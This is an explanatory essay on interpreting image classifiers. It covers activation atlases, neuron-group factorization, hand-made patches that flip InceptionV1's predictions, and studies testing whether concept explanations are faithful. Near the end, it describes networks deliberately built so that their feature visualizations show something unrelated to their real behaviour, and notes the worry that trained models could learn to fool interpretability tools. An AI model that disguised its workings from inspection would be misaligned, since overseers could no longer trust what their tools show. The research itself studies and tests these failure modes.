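The top left of the map shows animal heads, with eyes, fur and noses that could belong to almost any mammal. Below the heads come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then ground with no animal on it. The labels there include "sandbar" and things found on the ground, such as "doormat" and "ant". Further on, sand and rock give way to beaches and open water. The opposite side of the map has many variations of text, which would help in recognising "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". Above the text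 are people, and between the people and the animals is round fruit, arranged mostly by colour.

The labels are most informative where they don't match the pictures. Cells that show water support "starfish" and "sea lion" although no animal is visible. "Lakeside" and "hippopotamus" appear among "starfish" and "stingray", so this layer hardly distinguishes lakes from the sea. ImageNet has very few classes for people, yet people take up a whole region of the atlas. The labels there are for things people use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The network presumably learned to detect people because they often appear alongside the objects it is trained to classify.

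Skin in these pictures has a uniform colour, which Carter's team suspected reflects the training photographs. The team used those photographs both to train the network and to sample the activation vectors, and either use could have had this effect. An atlas of the same network sampled from a more varied set of photographs would help show how much each use contributed.

Some lines across the map also seemed meaningful. Along one line through the fruit region, the size and number of fruits in the frame change. Another line runs from a single person to a crowd, and a third from water to beach to rocky cliffs. In the plant region, the pictures become blurrier along one line. The team speculated that the network could use blur to judge size, because close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurred backgrounds.

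Carter and his co-authors warned that they had drawn these paths afterwards, on the flat map, and didn't necessarily know how the paths run in the full activation space. Suppose the water cell has the average (4,0,0) and the cliff cell (0,4,0). A smooth path between them should pass near (2,2,0), but a cell halfway between them on the map might have the average (1,1,5), which points mostly in a third direction. The pictures make such errors somewhat easier to notice, because each one comes from an average in the full space. But someone who looks through hundreds of pictures for a path that seems meaningful will probably find one. Calculating the angles between successive averages along a path would be a better check.

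### From textures to whole objects

In mixed3b, an early layer, the atlas consists of textures and simple patterns. The pictures in mixed4c suggest things that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and those in mixed5b are close to the classes themselves. Carter's Google announcement, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, follows "cabbage" through the three layers. The cells that support it are nonspecific in mixed3b, leaves of no particular plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. Part of this change comes from the architecture, because units in later layers respond to a larger area of the photograph and so can respond to more of an object at once.

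Carter's team also reported that new concepts appear as combinations of old ones. In mixed4c, sand and water are in separate cells, and both strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell seems to combine them. The later layer may have a pattern for sand beside water, which is plausible because a position in mixed5b covers enough of a photograph to include both. But the cell could also be a false average, like the ears and wheels of the previous section, with some photographs contributing sand and others water. We can't rule that out from a picture of the average.

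The layout of the maps also changes with depth. Mixed4a has one vague region for mammals. By mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and food between them, and from mixed4c to mixed4e the regions split into narrower and narrower "peninsulas". Earlier layers sort by texture and later ones by kind. Mixed4b places similar fabrics together, while later layers have particular types of clothing, and mixed5a distinguishes menus from crossword puzzles and rulers. The peninsulas are weaker evidence than the pictures because UMAP's settings affect how tightly points pack together. Measuring the angles between animal and human vectors in each layer would show whether they move apart in the network as well as on the map.

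### Fireboats and streetcars

A full atlas shows everything a layer represents, which is too much for someone who wants to know how the network recognizes one class. Carter and his co-authors therefore faded the cells that contribute less to a chosen class. Distill's online explorer offers the same filter for positive or negative influence, on grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320. The finest grid has 102,400 cells, so a million vectors would average about ten per cell.

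For "fireboat", three separate areas stood out at mixed4d, rather than the whole boats seen at mixed5b. The team summarized these areas as windows, a crane and water. The windows supported "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat". The team then made the same view for "streetcar" and compared the three areas, along with a fourth that was strong for streetcars. Buildings and water backgrounds were an easy way to tell the classes apart.

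Invented attributions show how this can work:

| Area of the map | Fireboat | Streetcar |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Crane | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Water | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Buildings | −0.3 | 0.9 |

A photograph with windows, a crane and water scores 2.7 for "fireboat" and 0.9 for "streetcar". One with windows and buildings scores 0.7 for "fireboat" and 2.3 for "streetcar". The windows favour "streetcar" in both, so the rest of the scene determines which class scores higher. The cell for windows would be labelled "streetcar", and someone searching the labels for "fireboat" would not find it.

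Adding up the areas is only approximately right in a layer as early as mixed4d. Carter's team offered the sum as an interpretation of the pictures and supported it with a couple of example photographs. They wrote that they had "cherry-picked" the close-ups of the two classes for brevity. They didn't remove the water from a photograph of a fireboat, or from its activations, to test whether the score would fall, as the map implies.

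### Maps of a single class

Fading leaves the cells where they were. To isolate a class completely, Carter and his co-authors discarded all the other vectors and arranged the remaining ones afresh, which they called a class activation atlas. They had two rules for choosing the vectors. One keeps a vector if its strongest attribution is to the chosen class. The other keeps it if its contribution to the class is large, even when it contributes more to some other class. With invented numbers for "snorkel" and a threshold of 1:

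| What the vector responds to | Attribution to "snorkel" | Largest other attribution | Strongest class | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 2.5 | 0.9, "scuba diver" | kept | kept |
| Blue background | 0.3 | 0.2, "scuba diver" | kept | dropped |
| Fish | 1.1 | 1.9, "coral reef" | dropped | kept |

The strongest-class rule tends to select evidence specific to the class, including weak evidence such as backgrounds. The size rule also includes things that appear alongside the class, such as fish around snorkellers.

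In Google's announcement, the class atlas for "red fox" shows pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, but also wooded and snowy backgrounds. The one for "ibex" shows horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides, and the one for "artichoke" shows the vegetable's texture at many sizes and some purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms. The network therefore uses surroundings as evidence along with parts of the object, which helps on typical photographs but could mislead it on unusual ones.

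The choice of rule matters a great deal for finding errors. A shark atlas built with the strongest-class rule would leave out any vector that supports "great white shark" but supports "baseball" even more. Carter's team used the size rule when they compared pairs of similar classes, and the odd cells they found were of this kind.

### From an odd picture to a prediction

To compare "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the team plotted the vectors that contribute to either class on one chart. A vector's horizontal position was the difference between its attributions to the two classes, so the horizontal axis has a meaning here, unlike in an ordinary atlas. The vertical position came from t-SNE, which placed similar vectors close together. If the attribution estimate is accurate, a vector with a difference of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of one class against the other.

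The "snorkel" side had bird-like creatures and clear tubes. The "scuba diver" side had shark-like creatures and a cell showing something round, shiny and metallic. That cell had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and his co-authors inferred that the network was recognizing air tanks with its detectors for steam locomotives. If so, adding a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller should push it towards "scuba diver". They tested this by pasting a picture resembling the cell into a photograph labelled "snorkel" and checking how the class scores changed.

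They did the same with "grey whale" and "great white shark". One cell on the shark side seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. It also appeared in the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark", where it had attributions to many kinds of balls, most strongly to "baseball". When the team added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top prediction changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

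This sequence makes sense if the baseball patch raises the shark and baseball scores at different rates. Suppose the logits for the whale photograph start at 10 for "grey whale", 9 for "great white shark" and 2 for "baseball", and each unit of patch size adds 1.5 to "great white shark" and 4 to "baseball". At size 1 the logits are 10, 10.5 and 6, so "great white shark" is highest. At size 3 they are 10, 13.5 and 14, so "baseball" is highest. "Great white shark" has the highest logit only at sizes between about 0.7 and 2.8.

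The example also suggests why the trick needs two classes that the network already treats as similar. If "great white shark" had started at 2 instead of 9, as it might for a photograph of a sofa, "baseball" would have stayed ahead of it at every size. "Great white shark" is also clearly wrong for a photograph of a whale and a baseball, whereas "baseball" would arguably be correct.

The third comparison was between "frying pan" and "wok". The cells on the wok side included something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original score less than the earlier patches had. The team thought this reasonable because the noodle cells were nearer the middle of the chart. They suspected that the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. In an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail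 activation atlases*, Carter called the link between noodles and woks "something we didn't know about before it was revealed through the atlas".

### Ten patches and a thousand photographs

A single altered photograph is weak evidence, because almost any change might alter the label of a photograph close to the border between two classes. The team therefore tried ten sample patches for each comparison, including the one already described, on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted to disguise. On average, about 2 in 5 photographs changed to the predicted class. Using the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size raised this to about 1 in 2.

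If that choice was made separately for each photograph, a rise to only 50 per cent would mean that the photograph and the patch matter much more than the corner. Four independent attempts that each work 40 per cent of the time would succeed at least once for 87 per cent of photographs. The 50 per cent would also be the success rate for an attacker who can try several versions and keep the best.

A patch also covers part of the photograph, which alone could lower the score of the original class. To check for this, Carter and his co-authors compared every patch with one of random noise. Noise is a good control for the effect of covering part of the photograph, but it doesn't resemble a real object. A patch of an unrelated object, such as a lemon, would have been a closer comparison because it would also measure the effect of adding an ordinary object where none belongs.

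Success rates varied widely between patches. According to OpenAI, the noodles fooled the network 45 per cent of the time, and some other patches succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time. Since the overall rate was near 40 per cent, other patches must have done much worse than the noodles.

The team wrote that not every pair of classes reveals such patches, that not every odd cell produces an effective one, and that they had tested only one network. They thought a different method would probably be better for finding patches systematically. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes directly to change the network's answer, are also far more reliable. The team was interested in these patches because people had designed them from their understanding of the network, and because the class atlases had revealed the weaknesses before anyone knew to look for them.

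In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues argued that it is easy to develop an interpretation of a network but harder to show that it is useful. They tested theirs by pasting objects into photographs. After seeing coloured circles in optimized patches, they guessed that adding a traffic light would make the classifier ResNet50 mistake a bee for a fly. In one photograph, the network went from 55 per cent confidence in a bee to 97 per cent in a fly. Optimized patches had an advantage over an atlas here because they were optimized on photographs of the class to be disguised, so the optimization could find features that mislead the network in that setting.

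The same researchers tried a baseline inspired by the atlas work, based on feature visualization, for turning Indian elephants into African elephants. They found no evidence that it suggested useful features. This doesn't show that a full class activation atlas would have failed too, because the baseline was not one and the test covered only one difficult pair of classes, which share most of their features.

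Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. For each pair of classes, their program optimized artificial patches and then searched 265,457 ordinary images for those that produced the most similar activations near the network's output. They ran it on ResNet18, a different network trained on ImageNet, for all nine successful ImageNet examples they knew of, three of them from the 2019 atlas article. The program found working images in all nine cases, and in most cases their features were similar to those of the originals. Some of the weaknesses are therefore not specific to InceptionV1, and some probably come from the training photographs the two networks share.

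Their wider tests give a better idea of how common such weaknesses are. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, and found ten images for each pair. Of these 50,000 images, 6.9 per cent made the network misclassify at least half of the photographs they were pasted into, after subtracting photographs it already misclassified. Pieces of photographs of the target class, used as a control, reached that level 10.4 per cent of the time. For unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only 1 image in 1,000 did. This agrees with the calculation for the whale and the sofa.

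### Features with more than one use

Carter and his co-authors called the locomotive and baseball cells "multi-use" features, detectors that react to very different things that look alike. The noodles are a different kind of error, because noodles don't look like a wok but often appear with one in photographs. OpenAI compared this with the correlations that lead to unfair or biased decisions. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell found both kinds of error in ResNet18. Pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, which they attributed to the training data. Black-and-white birds made it mistake other objects for killer whales, which they attributed to how the network represents images.

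The baseball cell shows an average over complete activation vectors, and it still has two meanings. Such multi-use features are a problem for the argument that led to the atlas. "Activation Atlas" compares neurons to letters and common combinations of neurons to words, so one might expect the mixed meanings of single neurons to disappear once the whole activation vector is visible.

The change in the whale photograph suggests that a baseball on its own raised the score for "great white shark". That shouldn't have happened if the baseball cell were another false average, made from some vectors for baseballs and others for sharks' mouths. The patch tests are therefore evidence that the mixing happens in the network and not only on the map, which is the main reason they matter for the question of units.

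The tests don't show where in the network the effect arises. Suppose a layer has one channel for red marks on white, one for round outlines and one for open jaws. A baseball produces (3, 2, 0) and a shark's mouth (3, 0, 2). If the weights from these channels to the "great white shark" logit are (0.5, −0.1, 1), the baseball adds 1.3 and the mouth adds 3.5. Weights of (0.3, 0.2, 1.3) give the same totals. With the first weights, the baseball's support for the shark comes only from the red-mark channel, and deleting that channel would change the baseball's contribution to −0.2. With the second, the round-outline channel also contributes, so 0.4 would remain.

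An atlas would look the same in both cases, because it shows only the whole vector and its attribution. Carter and his co-authors listed this among its limitations. They noted that activation vectors mix a few hundred neurons, and that the atlas finds interesting mixtures by sampling but completely loses the structure behind them. They "vaguely" suspected that a clever use of matrix factorization could recover some of that structure, but didn't yet know how.

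## Testing whether the pictures match what the network does

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* closes with two questions about its own interfaces. The first is whether neurons keep a fairly consistent meaning across images and whether feature visualization shows that meaning accurately. The second is whether attribution makes sense and whether the existing methods for it can be trusted. Olah and his co-authors answered yes to both, with reservations. They had drawn several pictures per neuron without a learned model of photographs, and had looked through the range of examples that excite each one. They acknowledged that neurons sometimes misfire, but thought it still useful to treat them as detectors.

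The people who built the interfaces ran those checks, which concern single neurons. A neuron group or an atlas cell can introduce further error because it represents many activations at once. The article's general standard still applies to all of them. A trustworthy interface should not lead its users to false conclusions about the model. Five checks make that standard measurable. In these checks, A is the table of activations and SH is the sum of the groups. For an atlas, the average of a cell replaces SH.

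| Check | How to carry it out | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Compare SH with A | The missing part may matter most to the output |
| Change in output | Put SH in place of A and run the later layers | The right answer for the wrong reasons |
| Stability | Repeat with other images, starting points or settings, and match up the directions | The same mistake every time |
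| Human prediction | Ask people to predict what a unit or the network will do | People may guess well without any explanation |
| Intervention | Remove or add the feature and compare the result with the prediction | The altered activations may be unlike any real ones |

### Replacing the activations with their reconstruction

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much a factorization loses. They compared NMF, PCA and k-means, and called the resulting directions concepts. They factorized the images of one class together and used the last block of the network. There, as in mixed5b, the logit is exactly linear in the activations:

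$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_{g} \bar S_g\,(H w_c)_g + \bar R\, w_c + b_c$$

The bars are averages over positions, w is the list of weights for class c, b is a constant, and R = A − SH is what the groups leave out. Each group's weight for a given class is therefore the same for every photograph. The second term is the attribution of R.

Zhang and his co-authors ran the reconstruction through the rest of the network for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 classes of birds, using 5 to 50 concepts. They measured how often the predicted label, chosen from only five classes, stayed the same, and how much the score of the correct class changed. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the NMF or PCA reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent.

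Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, put the three methods into one framework. All of them minimize the squared error between A and SH and differ only in what they allow S and H to contain. (Sparse autoencoders fit the same formula, with a trained network calculating S.) The researchers compared the three on the second-to-last layer of three classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet50 they found:

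| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

If the error is a ratio of lengths, NMF missed about a third of the sum of squares (0.57² = 0.32) and PCA missed 0.29, so restricting NMF to non-negative numbers increased the error only slightly. The k-means figure of 0.95 implies 20 concepts, since k-means uses one per input. NMF then used about 11 of the 20 for a typical input, which is a lot for a reader to keep in mind. The last column measures how far a reconstruction lies from the nearest real activation. PCA does worst because it can produce negative values, which never occur after a ReLU. The researchers preferred NMF as a compromise, though in this table it comes first only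 in the last column, where it ties with k-means.

A reconstruction can have a small error and still change the network's output a lot. Suppose two channels have activations (10, 1). The first has no effect on the choice between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", and each unit of the second favours the Labrador by 4 logits. A reconstruction of (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, less than 1 per cent of the sum of the squared activations, but it reduces the Labrador's probability against the cat from 98 per cent to 50. A reconstruction of (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 and leaves that probability unchanged.

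### Adding the classifier's answer to the factorization

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, built this concern into the method itself. They added a second term to the objective of NMF:

$$\min_{S,H\ge 0}\; \tfrac12\lVert A-SH\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\Vert\,q\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here p is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for the real activations, and q is the list it gives for the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two lists agree. For the reconstruction (10, 0) above, it is about 0.60. λ sets the weight of this agreement relative to reconstruction error. Lee and Seung's multiplication rule does not work for this objective, so the researchers used small gradient steps and set any negative entry to zero.

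They compared FACE with Zhang's method, called ICE, and with CRAFT, a method from 2022 that applies NMF to image crops. With ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes and 25 concepts, the averages over five runs were:

| Method | Squared error | KL | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

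The ranking by squared error is the reverse of the ranking by KL. The deletion score measures how fast accuracy falls as one removes the most important concepts, and the insertion score measures how fast it returns as one adds them to an empty representation. Higher is better for both. FACE's lead over CRAFT on KL is narrow here but wide with MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400). Another test used images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly. ResNet-34 gave FACE's reconstructions the correct label every time, but did so for CRAFT's reconstructions of only 40 per cent of the train images.

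The deletion and insertion scores are better evidence than a lower KL, because the method minimizes KL. The method's guarantee is also loose. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities add up to at most √(2·KL). For an image with a KL of 0.22, that limit is 0.66, which still allows about a third of the probability to move from one class to others.

A reconstruction can preserve the network's answer without preserving the reasons for it. Suppose the layer above has a third channel, which also favours the Labrador by 4 logits per unit but is silent on this photograph. The reconstruction (10, 0, 1) has a KL of zero and a squared error of only 2, yet 4 logits of its Labrador score come from the silent channel. This problem is relevant to the researchers' example of people with grey hair. The top concept was hair according to CRAFT, the forehead according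 to ICE and facial features according to FACE, and Bhusal and colleagues concluded that the model really relies on facial features. A higher deletion score makes that more likely, but nobody covered the hair or the face in the photographs to see which change mattered.

The weight λ also needs tuning. A value of 10⁻⁵ improved scores on ImageNet and on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, while values above about 1,000 lowered them. On a set of faces with four classes, the best value was around 100,000. The researchers list the lack of a study with people as a limitation, since the new term might make concepts harder to understand.

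### Stability

The instability scores in the 2023 comparison come from extracting concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, pairing the most similar directions and comparing their angles. If the score is 1 minus the cosine, NMF's 0.14 means that matching directions were typically about 31 degrees apart, and PCA's 0.38 means about 52 degrees. This favours NMF, even though its main weakness seemed to be that it has no unique solution. PCA's arbitrary signs may account for part of its poor score, if the comparison did not correct for them.

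The test varied the images but not the solver's starting point. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *CRAFT* that their factorization may not be unique, but were reassured by the low variation in their results between runs. However, they measured variation in concept importance scores, and two runs can have the same score but different groups, as with the two exact solutions for ears and wheels. Matching the directions, as the 2023 comparison did, is the better check, and it would be easy to apply to the six groups of the dog and cat photograph.

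### Asking people

Zhang and his co-authors also tested the claim that NMF groups are easier to interpret. They recruited 157 people online and split them between nine conditions (three methods, three combinations of network and photographs), so each condition had about 17. For each photograph, a participant saw one highlighted region and five candidate concepts from the same class, each shown as five example images, and chose the concept that matched. Guessing would give 20 per cent. The percentages correct were:

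| Network and photographs | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three networks, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. This supports what Olah and his co-authors had reported from experience, at least for the comparison with PCA. The test was fairly easy, however, because the researchers chose only photographs that strongly activated the target concept.

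With ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants were about equally confident whether they saw PCA concepts (78.3 per cent) or NMF concepts (77.7 per cent). But they were right only 37.8 per cent of the time with PCA, compared with 74.4 per cent with NMF. Their ratings of satisfaction and understanding also hardly differed between methods. A researcher's impression that a set of groups "seems meaningful" is therefore weak evidence, since people had the same impression of concepts they could not match to images.

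CRAFT's main experiment was more demanding, since participants had to predict the network's answers. CRAFT takes random crops from the photographs that the network assigns to one class and averages the activations of each crop over its positions. It then factorizes the result. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers on seven new images without one, and repeated this three times. The researchers divided each condition's average accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so 1 means no help:

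| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six heat-map methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE, which clusters image segments | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the first task, which used a biased classifier, CRAFT's users reached 95.5 per cent in the last round, against 62.9 per cent without explanations. In the leaf task, CRAFT's margin over ordinary heat maps was negligible. In the fox task, which Fel and colleagues chose to test complex failures, CRAFT's users averaged 52 per cent, while people with no explanation averaged 60 per cent. Each of the CRAFT and ACE conditions had only 22 to 32 people. Groups seem to help when the network has one simple fault that a picture can reveal. They may do nothing, or some harm, when its errors have no such pattern.

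A separate experiment asked 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. The experts chose correctly 70 per cent of the time and the others 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. CRAFT can also split a concept into narrower ones by factorizing the crops that activate it most at an earlier layer. With these narrower concepts, the experts' score rose to 75 per cent and the others' to 67 per cent, though the experts' gain could be due to chance. As a control, the researchers ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, and the resulting concepts reflected mainly colour.

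### Removing concepts and testing attribution

The second question from 2018 was whether attribution can be trusted. The answer so far is partial and depends on the layer. Fel and colleagues proved in 2023 that in the second-to-last layer, several methods rank concepts in the best possible order for the deletion and insertion tests. These include integrated gradients and activation times gradient, the method used in both Distill articles. In that layer, each concept adds its strength times a fixed weight to the logit, so removing the concept lowers the logit by that amount. The gradient alone can rank concepts in the wrong order. For example, a concept with strength 1 and weight 3 adds 3 to the logit, and one with strength 4 and weight 1 adds 4, but the gradient ranks the first higher.

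By the same measures, attribution was less faithful in earlier layers of ResNet50. This matters for the dog and the cat because their groups came from mixed4d, which is several blocks before the output. Fel and colleagues found that concept quality was also generally best in the last layer. But following the advice to work in that layer reveals little about the computation leading up to it.

CRAFT measures importance without gradients. It multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, runs the result through the later layers, and repeats this many times to measure how much of the variation in the output involves each concept, alone or together with others. In the earlier example, the output was the smaller of two activations, 3 and 2, and the gradient gave the 3 no credit. After random scaling, the 3 becomes the smaller in one third of cases, so CRAFT gives it some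 credit. In a test on 100,000 images, removing concepts in CRAFT's order lowered the network's score faster than removing them in the order given by gradients.

These deletion tests, like the FACE scores, remove concepts from a reconstruction that already lacks the remainder R, so the resulting activations may not resemble any that a photograph produces. Editing the network itself, as Hilton and colleagues did when they blinded the CoinRun agent, keeps the remainder and shows the effect on behaviour. In CRAFT's best-known example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, the kind people wear to clear snow. This explanation is persuasive, and editing the trousers out of the photograph would test it.

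### Whether a picture helps anyone predict a neuron

The neuron group icons and the atlas cells both depend on feature visualization, which, unlike photographs, supposedly isolates what makes a neuron respond. Photographs that excite a dog-eye detector also contain dog faces, so they do not show whether the detector responds to the eyes or the faces. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this supposed advantage on channels drawn at random from nine layers of InceptionV1.

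The experimenters took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the channel more. Four groups of 50 people each saw nine reference images for the channel, which were optimized pictures, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no references.

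With no references, people were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object matters. They were right 67 per cent of the time with optimized pictures, and between 66 and 67 per cent with the other kinds of reference. The optimized pictures therefore helped, but only about as much as a few well-chosen photographs. The two experts who took the test also did about equally well with every kind of reference. In the same group's previous study, people judged which of two different photographs excited a unit more, and photographs helped them more than optimized pictures did.

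The result weakens the strongest argument for optimized pictures, but they still have some use. Researchers can make one for a combination of channels that no single photograph shows cleanly, as the 2018 and 2019 articles did. Zimmermann's team did not test combinations.

### Networks built to produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a picture could be wrong altogether. They added a few units to InceptionV1 so that one output unit responds to feathers in photographs while its optimized picture shows a doughnut. The trick uses a small classifier, e, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. With f for the feather unit, d for the doughnut unit and k for a large constant, the wiring amounts to

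$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - k e) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f - k(1-e)\big)$$

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather (f = 8, d = 1, e = 1) gives 0 + 8 = 8. An optimized image has e = 0, so the second term is zero and the output equals d. The optimization starts from noise, which the classifier easily recognizes, so every increase in the output comes from the doughnut unit. The researchers did this for the whole last layer, and with a small change they could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, and most of that drop came from errors by the small classifier, which was right 99.49 per cent of the time.

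Their second trick needs no classifier. Optimized pictures usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so an added component can stay at zero until the activation passes the highest value that photographs reach. In a ResNet-50, this made optimization produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of a layer, with no change in accuracy.

Both networks are artificial, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the scenario may rarely be plausible, but the networks show that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. The researchers then looked for a milder mismatch in ordinary networks. If a picture of "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should excite much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. Taking the similarity between two cat photographs as the best achievable score, they found that the pictures instead excite largely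 different units. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a reliable picture without already knowing a good deal about the network.

The baseball patches of 2019 are a partial answer, because they show that what at least some pictures suggest about an ordinary network also holds for photographs. The researchers do not call the method useless, but they want networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable. In 2018, Olah and his co-authors proposed training networks with feedback from interpretability tools, and warned that a network might learn to look right in the interface while "fooling us". The hand-built circuits prove that such networks exist, but the experiment does not address whether training would ever produce one.

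### How far the tests reach

Zhang's study, CRAFT, the 2023 comparison and FACE all test neuron groups that differ from those in the Distill notebook. Their groups come from many images of a class, mostly in the last layers, and participants looked at photographs or crops. The 2018 groups came from one photograph in a middle layer and were shown as optimized icons. The advantage of NMF over PCA probably carries over to them, since it comes from not allowing subtraction, but the accuracy and stability figures may not. Zimmermann's and Geirhos's experiments used the same network and kind of picture as the Distill work, but tested single units rather than groups.

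None of these studies tested an atlas directly. The closest is a map in the 2023 comparison, which uses UMAP to arrange photographs of one class by the importance of their concepts. For each region, the map gives the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly. Among lemons, this was only 40 per cent in the region for piles of round yellow objects. Unlike an atlas, though, the map contains no averaged activations or optimized pictures of them.

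The checks would be simple to run on a real atlas by replacing each sampled vector with the average of its cell, running the later layers and measuring how much the output changes. In the mixed cell of ears (4,0) and wheels (0,4), the average (2,2) has a squared error of 8 for every vector, half of the vector's sum of squares. If a later layer computes the smaller of the two activations, the squared error understates the damage, because both real vectors give 0 and the average gives 2. The k-means results give some reason to expect large errors. K-means also replaces every vector with an average, and it reconstructed the activations worst of the three methods even though it chose its averages to minimize the error. The atlas groups vectors by their position on a flat map, without choosing the cells to minimize that error.

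## Why the circuits work returned to neurons, and what came of directions

A neuron group and an atlas cell are both lists of weights, one per channel, that feature visualization can turn into a picture. In the 2018 method, the activation vector at each position is roughly a sum of the groups, so a reader can see that one spot is part ear and part wheel. But in an atlas, each vector belongs to a single cell, and the atlas doesn't record how a cell for sand beside water is related to the cells for sand and for water.

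| | Neuron groups (2018) | Activation atlas (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs used | One | Up to a million |
| Number of pictures | 5 or 6 in the examples | 400 on the coarsest grid |
| What an activation vector becomes | A sum of groups | A member of one cell |
| What the method loses | Whatever the photograph doesn't contain | How patterns combine |

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* attributes the loss in the last row to the number of possible combinations. Even a layer of only 200 neurons, each either on or off, would have about 10⁶⁰ combinations. Carter and his co-authors therefore thought an atlas gave little help in thinking about new combinations of directions. They suggested that matrix factorization might help, though they did not yet know how. In effect, they wanted a method that described activations as sums, as the 2018 work did, but with the coverage of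 the 2019 atlas.

Collins and colleagues' stacked factorization already had both properties on a small scale, with a few groups for photographs of one kind of thing. But a few groups can't describe a layer used for 1,000 classes, and with as many groups as channels, the factorization can return the channels themselves. A method with many directions needed a criterion that favored meaningful ones.

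### Features as directions, studied one neuron at a time

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative. They proposed that features are the basic unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They defined a direction as any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which also covers neuron groups and atlas cells. Their glossary refers readers to the 2018 and 2019 articles for intuition. But they wrote that they often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons, and nearly all their examples are single neurons.

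One reason the group returned to neurons is that they had begun to study weights, which a network stores as connections from neuron to neuron. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one in mixed3b form a 5-by-5 grid, and the large positive weights in the grid trace a curve. The glossary also gives the formula for the weight between two directions, so circuits between directions are possible. But someone has to choose the directions first, whereas the network already has its neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, two of the group, Olah and Schubert, had admitted with Mordvintsev that they had almost no clue how to choose directions.

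Single neurons also permit stronger tests. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence:

- optimized pictures of the neurons show curves;
- the photographs that excite them contain curves;
- they respond to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or corners;
- as a photograph rotates, one detector falls silent and the next in the family takes over;
- the weights that feed them amount to a method for detecting curves;
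- later neurons use them to build circles and spirals;
- weights set by hand on that understanding produce similar detectors.

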